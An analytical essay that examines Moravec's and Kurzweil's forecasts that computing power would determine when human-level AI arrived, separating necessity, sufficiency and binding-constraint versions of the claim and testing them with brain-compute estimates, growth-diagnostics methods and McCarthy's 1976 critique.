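# Was computing power necessary, sufficient or the binding constraint? Testing the hardware thesis of Moravec and Kurzweil

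## The forecast that computing power would decide when AI arrived

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil are the best-known proponents of the idea that growth in computing power would determine when human-level artificial intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) arrived. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked on robot vision since the early 1970s and kept finding that his computers were far too slow for it. Kurzweil, an American inventor, built speech-recognition systems and later wrote popular books about the future of technology. Around the turn of the century, each man published an estimate of the human brain's processing speed and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it sometime in the 2020s.

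Moravec and Kurzweil used the same method. They estimated how many elementary operations a computer would have to perform each second to do what a brain does. They then plotted price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, over as much history as the records allowed, and extended the curve until it crossed the brain estimate. If $1,000 buys a speed P today, and price-performance doubles every T years, then $1,000 will buy the brain's speed B after T × log2(B/P) years. The logarithm accounts for much of the method's appeal, because a forecaster who misjudges the brain's speed by a factor of a thousand gets the date wrong by only about ten doubling times.

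An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, which a computer carries out as a long series of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. AI researchers now usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers that need not be whole. FLOP measure the amount of computation done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" is less precisely defined than MIPS or FLOP/s. Conversions between these three units of speed are rough, accurate to within a factor of about ten.

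### Two estimates of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he knew how to program a computer to do a similar job. By his account, each of the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina processes roughly ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

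The figure of 100,000 is less certain than it looks. Moravec described the retina as a little under a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That gives it a volume of about 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes the ratio of brain to retina nearer 30,000. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith collected measurements that put the ratio by volume anywhere from 4,000 to 100,000.

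Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent, for chess, to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought this fitted, because Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check doesn't add much support for his estimate.

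Kurzweil counted parts instead. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells; he gave each one an average of 1,000 connections to others, and each connection 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil published this figure, which is 200 times Moravec's, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He repeated it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and called it conservatively high.

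The two men were estimating different things. Moravec's total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He estimated the computing power needed by an efficient program that reproduces what groups of a thousand neurons achieve together. Kurzweil estimated the computation in the activity of the tissue itself, at 200,000 calculations per second for each neuron. Carlsmith calls Moravec's method functional and Kurzweil's mechanistic. His own range, which rests mainly on the mechanistic method, runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and includes both men's totals.

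### From a speed to a date

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, a difference of 7.6 doublings. In the late 1990s both men believed that price-performance was doubling about once a year, so their disagreement about the brain changes the forecast date by less than eight years. Under the formula Kurzweil published for his curve, $1,000 buys Moravec's 10^14 calculations per second in 2016 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 late in 2023. Kurzweil remarked that errors of several orders of magnitude would move his prediction by relatively few years.

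That was true only while the yearly doubling lasted. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors (the type of chip on which most AI now runs) released between 2006 and 2021. Their speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. At that pace, the same 200-fold gap takes about nineteen years to close. For AI chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 1.7 years, which would shorten that to thirteen years.

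Moravec did not give the earlier date, although his threshold was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's. He expected 100 million MIPS in home computers "before 2030", while Kurzweil gave 2023 in one part of his essay and about 2020 in another. This is partly because Moravec's date implies slower growth. By his account, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, and 100 million MIPS is 26.6 doublings beyond that. Computers would get there in 2016 or 2017 at one doubling a year, but not until about 2030 at one every eighteen months, the pace he gave for the 1980s. Kurzweil also assumed that from 2000 onwards the relevant machines would be specialised for brain-like calculations and at least 100 times cheaper to run than ordinary processors. He estimated that this brought his date forward by about six years. The assumption offsets a good part of the 200-fold difference in thresholds, and the near-agreement of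 the two dates is weaker support for either of them than it seems.

The choice of $1,000 matters more than any of this. Moravec picked it because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. The largest supercomputers of 1998, at tens of millions of dollars each, were already within a factor of a hundred of his threshold. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he didn't expect anybody to use such a machine to imitate one human being. A $20 million computer costs 20,000 times as much as a $1,000 one. That is a difference of 14 doublings, nearly twice as many as separate his estimate of the brain's computing power from Kurzweil's.

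### Can the retina stand for the brain?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), published by the same journal, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He wrote that the retina is highly optimised and rather repetitive, and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may hold significantly more computing power. He thought volume was a poor basis for comparing such different tissues and preferred to count neurons. The retina has about 10^8 neurons and the brain, by his figures, has 10^11 to 10^12, so by neuron count the brain is equivalent to only 1,000 to 10,000 retinas.

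Sandberg concluded from this that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small. That is a slip, because a smaller ratio lowers the estimate, to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. But he also offered a separate calculation that gives a higher figure. He assumed that the cortex consists of about 10^8 columns, groups of roughly 100 neurons that act as a unit, and that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's number and half of Kurzweil's. Sandberg's two corrections therefore differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

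Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count. Evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should favour computation per unit of volume, not per cell. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled a first estimate of 10^12 in the 1970s, from counting switching events in the brain, and then 10^13 in the mid-1980s, from scaling up the retina by neuron count, as Sandberg did. He switched to volume, and to 10^14, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He agreed with Sandberg that the retina is untypical, but couldn't tell whether this made his estimate too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average tissue, which would make 10^14 too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent,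 so it may have better designs, which would make the estimate too low.

Moravec conceded nothing on counting signals. He wrote that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". This focus on results seems to be the retina method's greatest strength, as another exchange in the same commentary shows. Paul Hughes asked about microtubules, protein filaments inside each neuron, which he thought might take part in the computing and raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from the whole retina as a working unit. If a 1,000-MIPS computer produces the same results, that figure already accounts for whatever goes on inside the cells.

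Moravec's argument holds only if the computer produces the same results as the retina, and later neuroscience casts doubt on that. Carlsmith lists several things the retina does besides detecting edges and movement, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to changes in light. Researchers have also trained models to predict the signals of retinal cells. Carlsmith estimates that these models would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover one retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaled up to a brain, that gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He treats this as weak evidence, because the models may be far larger than the task requires and nobody has run them on a whole retina. Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%, and stresses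 that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

### Running a system and training one

Every number so far describes running compute, the operations per second that a finished system needs while it works. Producing the AI systems of the 2020s also takes computation, and much more of it.

Most of them are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple rule to the next units. Engineers start with random weights and run the network on training data, such as text, labelled photographs or recorded games. They measure how far its output is from the right answer, and a training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this a huge number of times,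 and the total number of operations is the training compute. Training produces what Carlsmith calls "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". One image classifier that he cites uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more.

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, a computer at Moravec's brain speed would need about 32,000 years to complete a run of that size, and one at Kurzweil's speed would need about 160 years. A $1,000 machine might therefore be fast enough to run a human-level system but far too slow to train one.

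Moravec and Kurzweil both distinguished between training a machine and running it. Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that fits in a robot, to do the learning once and copy the results into every robot sold. Kurzweil described training a single research computer to recognise speech over several years, using thousands of hours of recordings, after which anyone could download the trained patterns in seconds. But both based their dates on the computing speed needed to run a machine, and did not count the computing needed to train it.

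Computing power, algorithms and data are each insufficient alone, although each can partly substitute for the others. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute, and a network trained on more data can often match a larger one. In the 1970s an AI researcher typically shared a machine that ran at just under 1 MIPS, which on Moravec's figures was too slow by a factor of a hundred million. The researcher also had no proven way to train a large neural network, and nothing like the web's worth of text to train it on. Since all three were lacking, the claim that hardware was the bottleneck needs explaining.

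## Three claims that the thesis can mean

The thesis can mean that human-level AI could not be built without a certain amount of computing power. It can mean that human-level AI would follow once that amount was available. Or it can mean that at some particular time, more computing power would have advanced AI more than anything else would. People arguing about Moravec and Kurzweil often switch between these meanings, although evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

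A little notation helps to keep them apart. Suppose that a single number, A, measures AI capability, and that it depends on compute (C), on methods (M), meaning algorithms and the know-how to use them, and on data (D):

A = f(C, M, D).

No real scale covers everything people can do, but the logic of the claims doesn't depend on the units. H stands for the human level, and C* for the amount of compute that supposedly makes the difference. For Moravec and Kurzweil, C* is the hardware threshold, the computing speed that each man thought would match the brain.

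The necessity claim is that A stays below H whenever C is much smaller than C*, no matter how good the methods or how plentiful the data. The sufficiency claim is that once C reaches C*, A reaches H, either at once or within a stated time, as methods and data catch up. The binding-constraint claim is that, with inputs at their levels on a given date, a modest increase in C would raise A more than a comparable increase in M or D. The first two claims concern the level of compute, while the third concerns how much capability would rise with a small increase from the current level, so a field can be far below C* and still gain almost nothing from a faster computer.

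"Much smaller" has to mean more than ten times smaller, because converting between instructions, calculations and FLOP introduces an error of about that size. A human-level program would refute the claim if it ran on a thousandth of Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second, but not if it ran on a tenth.

"Comparable" is harder to define. Methods have no natural unit, so researchers often measure them by the compute they save. For example, a method that gives the same performance for half the compute counts as a doubling. On that measure, doubling M and doubling C have the same effect by definition, so comparing them tells us nothing. A fair comparison is between what an extra million dollars, or an extra year of work, would have achieved if it had gone into computers and what it would have achieved if it had gone into researchers or data.

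None of the three claims implies another. Oxygen is necessary for human-level AI, because researchers need it, but it has never been the binding constraint on an AI project. If a team's image classifier improves only when the team pays people to label more photographs, labels are its binding constraint. They are still not necessary if some other method can learn from unlabelled photographs. An accurate working simulation of a human brain would be sufficient for human-level AI, but it is not the only way to achieve it.

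### A worked example

Suppose that capability equals the smallest of the three inputs, A = min(C, M, D), and that compute stands at 4, methods at 10 and data at 6. Capability is then 4. Economists call the improvement from loosening a constraint by one unit its shadow price. Here compute has a shadow price of 1, while methods and data have a shadow price of 0, because more of either changes nothing. The picture shifts as compute grows:

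| Compute | Capability | Gain from one more unit of compute | Gain from one more unit of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

At 6, compute and data are equally limiting, and more of one doesn't help without more of the other. Beyond that, data is the binding constraint, and spending more on computers achieves nothing until somebody finds more data.

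If the human level is 8, compute of 8 is necessary, since no methods or data can make up for less. Compute is also the binding constraint at the start. But it isn't sufficient, because capability stops at 6 however much compute is added. Someone who watched capability rise from 4 to 6 as computers improved, and predicted it would reach 8, would have been wrong even though compute was the binding constraint throughout that rise, as they believed.

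A different function nearly reverses the answers. Let capability be the cube root of the product, A = (C × M × D)^(1/3), so more of one input can make up for less of another. The same inputs now give a capability of 6.2. One more unit of compute adds 0.48, one more unit of data 0.33 and one more unit of methods 0.20. Compute is still the tightest constraint, but every input has a positive shadow price, so "binding" is a matter of degree. To reach a capability of 8, the product must be 512. With methods at 10 and data at 6, raising compute to about 8.5 would achieve this, so more compute alone is now sufficient. It is no longer necessary, because raising methods to 16 and data to 8 would also achieve it with compute still at 4.

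Economists describe how readily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. It is 0 for the minimum, 1 for the product, and higher when inputs are easier still to swap. In the standard family of such functions, an elasticity below 1 means that a given capability requires at least a certain amount of each input, however plentiful the others are, and that increasing one input alone raises capability only up to a limit set by the others. At 1 or above, neither constraint applies. Much of the dispute over necessity and sufficiency is therefore about the value of this elasticity, which is very hard to measure.

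Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computers for experiments and researchers' mental work in AI research. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. In a second model, which allowed for the growing compute needs of leading-edge experiments, the elasticity was near 0, as in the minimum. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on whether compute would hold back software-driven progress as mixed. If economists can't settle the figure for the best-documented years of AI research, confident statements about the 1970s or 1990s deserve some suspicion.

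### Necessary for which programs, and for what work?

A necessity claim can be about all possible programs or only those that people were likely to find. One human-level program on a small computer would refute the claim about all possible programs, but repeated failures to write one could not confirm it, because a cleverer program might remain undiscovered. Confirming it would require showing that the task itself needs more computing power than a small computer has.

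Moravec offered the beginnings of such an argument in *Ripples and Puddles*. He found it plausible that existing hardware was already sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. A 1 MIPS computer that receives a megabyte a second can execute only one instruction per byte, and it is hard to see how any program could make sense of a scene that way unless it ignored most of the picture. This sets a minimum speed for all programs, but the minimum is low, and getting from 1 MIPS to Moravec's threshold takes a further argument about how much work each byte requires.

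The weaker claim, about programs people were likely to find, is more plausible but less exact, because what people are likely to find depends on how many of them are looking, for how long, and with what equipment. A larger computer can therefore be necessary for finding a program that would run well on a smaller one.

The thesis may be about the compute needed to run a system, to train it or to discover how to build it. Carlsmith's image classifier took a billion times as much compute to train as it takes to label a picture. Suppose its designers had tried a thousand designs that each took about as much compute to train. Discovery would then have taken a thousand times as much compute as training the final design, and the three answers to how much compute the classifier "needed" would span twelve orders of magnitude. The model of AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*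 (2026) similarly separates the compute that trains models, the compute that researchers use for experiments and the compute that runs AI systems while they help with the research. A shortage of any one can slow progress even if the others are ample.

Discovery also complicates the function f, which holds only for a single date. The methods available at that date depend partly on the experiments researchers had enough compute to run earlier. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) already relied on this point in arguing that more processing power would let researchers test schemes that were too slow to try. Compute can therefore matter both for running existing methods and for finding better ones. Crediting an advance to "better methods" leaves open how much compute it took to develop them.

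### Sufficient how soon?

Immediate sufficiency means that existing methods would reach human level as soon as computers passed the threshold. It is the boldest version and the easiest to check. Delayed sufficiency means that researchers with cheap, fast machines would develop the missing methods within some number of years. Unless that number is specified, the claim can't be tested, because it is compatible with any delay.

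Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reconstructed a delayed version of the thesis that they attributed to Moravec, among others. In this version, hardware more powerful than the brain becomes cheap within several decades, and software for human-level AI probably follows within two decades after that. Human-level AI therefore probably arrives before 2060. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the same talk, allowed 30 years for the software and gave a final date of 2070. The two summaries of the talk differ by a decade, so the deadline was only a rough estimate.

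Sandberg noted that critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to software, arguing that a fast computer comes with no instructions for making it intelligent. He suggested that the software might arrive long after the hardware if AI depends on rare insights and each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before. In that case, 10,000 researchers working for a year probably can't do what 1,000 would do in ten. Adding machines or people wouldn't shorten the wait by much.

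The starting date for a deadline also depends on the computer's price. If price-performance doubles every year, a $1,000 computer reaches the required power 14 years after a $20 million one. At Epoch AI's slower pace for graphics processors, the gap is about 35 years. A forecaster who leaves the price open can move the deadline by that many years.

If the claim is only that AI would *probably* follow, a missed deadline weakens it without refuting it. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of human-level AI within twenty years of the threshold and a sceptic gives 20%, then twenty years without it shift the odds by a factor of four towards the sceptic, who had put an 80% chance on that outcome against the forecaster's 20%. If AI arrives in time, the odds shift by the same factor towards the forecaster. Even then, the timing doesn't show that computing power was the cause, since the decisive idea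 might have worked just as well on the computers of twenty years earlier.

Shulman and Sandberg distinguish between hardware-limited and software-limited AI. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system should run on roughly the largest machine its builders can afford, with little computing power left to run more copies. If software is the limit, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, and the first system will have far more computing power available than it needs, a surplus that Sandberg calls a hardware overhang. The amount of spare computing power when the first system arrives is therefore evidence of whether hardware or software was the limit.

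### Four tests of a binding constraint

A claim that something is the binding constraint needs a date, because loosening one constraint makes another binding. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain. But they wrote that "the major obstacle" was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. They denied that compute was the binding constraint in 1955, but left open the possibility that more of it was necessary.

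Development economists face much the same problem, since a poor country usually lacks many things at once. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advised governments to begin with the constraints that have the highest shadow prices, meaning those whose loosening would clearly bring a large direct benefit. It focused on direct benefits because the indirect effects on the economy's other problems are hard to calculate and can even be negative.

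They also warned against simply targeting the largest distortion. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, but if firms there see nothing worth investing in, abolishing the tax will hardly affect growth. Similarly, in AI, showing that computers are a million times slower than the brain establishes the size of the shortage, but the shadow price of computing power could still be almost zero if nobody has a program that would use the extra speed.

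*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) developed the approach into a guide for practitioners. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American government aid agency, uses four tests from the guide to choose what to fund. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* explains that a factor can bind only where its supply is low and demand for it is strong. Little lending in a country may mean that banks won't lend or that nobody wants to borrow, and cheap credit helps only in the first case. Low use of computers in AI research may likewise reflect either short supply or weak demand.

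The tests start with the shadow price of computing, which is how much researchers would gain from having a little more of it. A high shadow price is a sign of strong demand. The market price of computing fell for decades, but that alone doesn't show whether researchers would have gained much from more of it. Where a laboratory shares one machine and charges nobody, queues and night shifts are signs of a high shadow price.

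Next, relaxing a binding constraint should improve results. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, describe a case where more schooling did not bring growth. Ghana expanded its schooling greatly after 1970 and its income per person stagnated, while Thailand added less schooling and its economy boomed. Too few years of schooling was evidently not the binding constraint on Ghana's growth. In AI, this test is hard to apply when compute, data and the number of researchers all grow together, so the most useful cases are those where one of them increases sharply and the others do not change.

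People should also be giving up time or money to get round the constraint. A programmer who spends months rewriting working software in machine code to make it faster is substituting labour for computing power, which would be pointless if computing power were not scarce.

Finally, those who need the least of the scarce resource should do best. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* relates Hausmann's example that the Sahara has many camels and hardly any hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there. If compute was the binding constraint on AI, the branches of the field that needed little of it should have flourished while those that needed a lot stagnated or never got started.

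Rodrik used the camels to warn against asking successful firms what holds them back, since those firms have adapted to the shortage. Hahn objected that a camel might still worry a lot about water, and suggested separating what slows existing firms from what prevents new ones from appearing. Both points bear on the testimony of AI researchers. People who built a career on slow computers had presumably chosen problems that slow computers could handle. They might well have said that they lacked ideas, while someone whose approach needed a thousand times more power had left the field or never entered it.

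The tests can also be too easy to pass. The economist Valerie Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, complained that in practice almost any problem can be made to look like a major constraint in some context. MCC's *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis* put the average number of binding constraints found per country at 3.5, which is more than the word "bottleneck" suggests. The remedy, as Santos and Hani insist, is to judge each factor relative to the others. To show that compute was binding in some year, one must show that it does better on the tests than methods and data do, not just that researchers wanted more of it.

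### McCarthy's reply to Moravec

John McCarthy, who co-wrote the 1955 proposal, ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a graduate student in the 1970s. In May 1976 Moravec drafted an essay on the shortage of processing power, which he put at a factor of about a million. McCarthy replied that month in a short set of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976).

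McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence, or human-level vision, even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. This is a doubt about immediate sufficiency, because it assumes the methods of 1976 and leaves open what people might invent once they had the machines. He was bolder about necessity, and thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". This denies that every possible program needs much more compute, but it concerns only the running of a finished system.

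He then conceded a good deal, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power Moravec proposes". The two men were therefore closer than a quick reading of either suggests, since compute might be unnecessary in principle and still be what researchers most needed in practice.

Moravec and McCarthy did disagree flatly about brute force, meaning methods that try vast numbers of possibilities with little insight into which ones matter. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that computers were merely too slow to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture of a million dots, and human vision involved about a thousand such operations, so processing one picture would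 take 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer machine would cut the 44 hours to about nine. If vision lacked only speed, he argued, Moravec should be able to demonstrate it.

This is a good argument, because a program that lacks only speed should give the right answer slowly. Nobody in 1976 had a program that would see as well as a person if left to run for two days. That is strong evidence against immediate sufficiency, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people needed more compute to find such a program. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher could process fewer than 200 pictures a year, and a method that has to learn from a million photographs would need about 5,000 years to process each of them once.

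In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them", though he acknowledged that some people believed AI required much faster computers as well as new ideas. He argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting computation for understanding. He expected that better understanding would one day allow human-level play with far less computation.

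Under this rule, almost no evidence can count against his position. No matter how many tasks are solved only with large computers, each success can count as another sign of the programmers' ignorance. He may have been right that an efficient program exists, but only the program itself could prove it. Even if he was right, compute could still have been the binding constraint for decades, because researchers had to use the methods they knew.

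### What would confirm or refute each claim

The table lists the evidence that bears on each version. The evidence listed under sufficiency applies only if the forecaster has named a threshold and a price, and a deadline if the claim allows for delay. Without these, no outcome could count against the claim.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for any possible program | An argument from the task itself that no program could manage with much less compute | One human-level program that runs on much less |
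| Necessary for programs people were likely to find | Capable teams keep failing with little compute, then succeed with similar ideas and much more | A team discovers, trains and runs a human-level system on machines that earlier researchers could have afforded |
| Sufficient at once | Existing methods reach human level as soon as computers pass the threshold | Computers pass the threshold and existing methods fall short |
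| Sufficient after a stated delay | Human-level AI arrives before the deadline, through methods that depend on the new compute | The deadline passes without it |
| Probably sufficient | Arrival before the deadline supports the claim but can't prove it | A missed deadline counts against the claim, more heavily the more confident the forecaster was |
| Binding constraint at a stated date | Researchers give up a lot to get compute, results improve when they get it, they go to great lengths to save it, and work that needs little of it does best | Machines stand idle, extra compute brings little improvement, or the same money spent on methods or data brings more |

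## What Moravec claimed

Moravec wrote about AI's shortage of computing power from the mid-1970s until 2009, and he revised his thresholds and dates several times. He made each of the three claims at some point, though not with equal confidence.

### The missing ingredient

In the 1976 essay that McCarthy answered, Moravec wrote that many people's ideas of how to build AI were missing "an essential ingredient", processing power. He supported his claim of a millionfold shortage with the vision figures that McCarthy used against him and with a count of switching events. If 40 billion neurons each change state up to 1,000 times a second, the nervous system has about a million times the capacity of the PDP-10, the computer that most AI laboratories then used.

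Moravec didn't argue that every possible program needs a million PDP-10s, although the word "essential" suggests a necessity claim. He mostly wrote about how slow computers affect research. He complained that the shortage of computing power was "distorting our work, creating problems where there are none" and sending effort in the wrong direction. This is a claim that computing power was the binding constraint, and he soon supported it with an example.

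Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, described his own project, a program to steer a vehicle past obstacles using a television camera. The program needed several minutes of computing for each picture. He often couldn't tell whether a change had helped until the program had worked through tens of pictures, so a test took hours. He couldn't reasonably try many of his ideas, because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100 and each run would have taken days or weeks. For instance, the vehicle moved two feet between pictures. Taking them closer together would have required very little new programming and was, he thought, "almost certain to improve things". This is very direct evidence of a high shadow price, since he could name an improvement that only a faster computer would let him make. But it comes from one researcher in computer vision, a field that has to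 process unusually large amounts of raw data.

Moravec made a much stronger claim in the sentence that McCarthy called false, about "known brute force solutions to most AI problems". It implies that enough computing power would solve those problems immediately, with nothing left to discover. Moravec kept the sentence in 1977 and again in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), but he did not identify any of the solutions in the passage.

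### Does enough power make anything fly?

The 1976 essay's line "With enough power anything will fly" sounds like the same claim. Moravec was comparing AI with the history of aircraft. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible. He wrote that building an aircraft with too little power for its weight was "heartbreakingly difficult", whereas with enough power even a shingle would fly.

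A shingle flies badly, though, and in Moravec's account the engineers still have to learn aerodynamics, which is easier once they have some poor aeroplanes to experiment with. He expected AI to develop the same way. Researchers with fast computers would compare schemes that had been too slow to try, build "inefficient kludges", and use those to build better systems. The final systems would be as efficient and clever as anything theorists might design, "but sooner, because more of the labor has been done by machines".

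"Sooner" implies that theorists would also succeed, given more time, so the analogy describes a faster route. It supports the claim that compute was the binding constraint, with compute helping mainly by aiding discovery. It gives little support to the claim that compute was necessary, because something heartbreakingly difficult is still possible, and none to the claim that compute would be immediately sufficient. The sentence about brute force was a stronger claim than the slogan.

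Moravec expected the faster route to lead to intelligence because intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and molluscs. He described a film in which an octopus pulls the cork from a sunken fishbowl to get at the lobster inside, and noted that crows can tell up to seven objects apart at a glance without counting them. If evolution had produced intelligence more than once, he reasoned, it might not be so hard to build.

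He also explained how evolution and engineers can avoid a hopeless search. Finding the best arrangement of many parts by trial takes effort that grows exponentially with the number of parts, but building small assemblies first and then combining them takes much less. If each part doubles the number of arrangements, a hundred parts have 2^100 arrangements, or about 10^30. Ten assemblies of ten parts have only 2^10 each, about 10,000 in all, plus another thousand or so for the ways of fitting the assemblies together. The result will be clumsier than the best possible design, but Moravec accepted this because the alternative was no design at all.

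### The forecast for 1986

In 1976, Moravec expected the hardware to be available within ten years. He estimated that $1,000, split evenly between processor and memory at bulk prices, already bought a computer somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10. He thought a million such machines, costing a billion dollars, would match a person. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the same power, "putting human equivalence within reach". In 1977 he added that his design for linking the processors could provide a way to achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

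By Moravec's own later figures, $1,000 bought only 1 MIPS in 1990, roughly the speed of one PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought about a thousandth of the power he had forecast for 1986. If price-performance then doubled every year, a million dollars would have bought the full amount around 2000, some fourteen years late. This counts against his price forecast but doesn't test whether AI would follow from the hardware, because the hardware wasn't available.

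In 2004 Moravec remembered the plan differently, as an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme that would have linked a million processors in about ten years "for a few billion dollars". He dated the first write-up to 1974, so he may have had an earlier draft in mind. The 1976 text gives a figure of a million dollars, and its forecast doesn't depend on a national project, so the missed date is harder to excuse than it would be under the plan he recalled.

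### Later dates and thresholds

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the threshold to 10 trillion operations per second, ten times the figure he remembered from the 1970s. *The Universal Robot* (1991) repeats this figure, equating it to the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the threshold before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

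In a heading in the book, he promised human equivalence in 40 years, or about 2028. In a description of the book published by the Social Science Research Council, this equivalence covers perceiving and acting as well as reasoning. According to the same description, robots would need 10 trillion calculations per second "at the least". The critical factor was mobility, because a machine that moves around has to learn far more about the world than one that stays still. Both points suggest that he thought the hardware was necessary but not sufficient.

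The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky read the book differently. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec forecasts strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". On that forecast, computing power would be sufficient as soon as a supercomputer could provide enough of it. The real Moravec attached the 2010 date only to the hardware and expected human equivalence about twenty years later, when the hardware would be cheap.

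But the dialogue does expose a weak point, because it is unclear why anyone would have to wait for a cheap machine. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found Moravec's $1,000 price hard to understand. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and a worker can earn several hundred times that. Grace thought people would build a human-level AI by the time it cost about $1 million. At the growth rates of the 1990s, that makes the hardware date a decade earlier.

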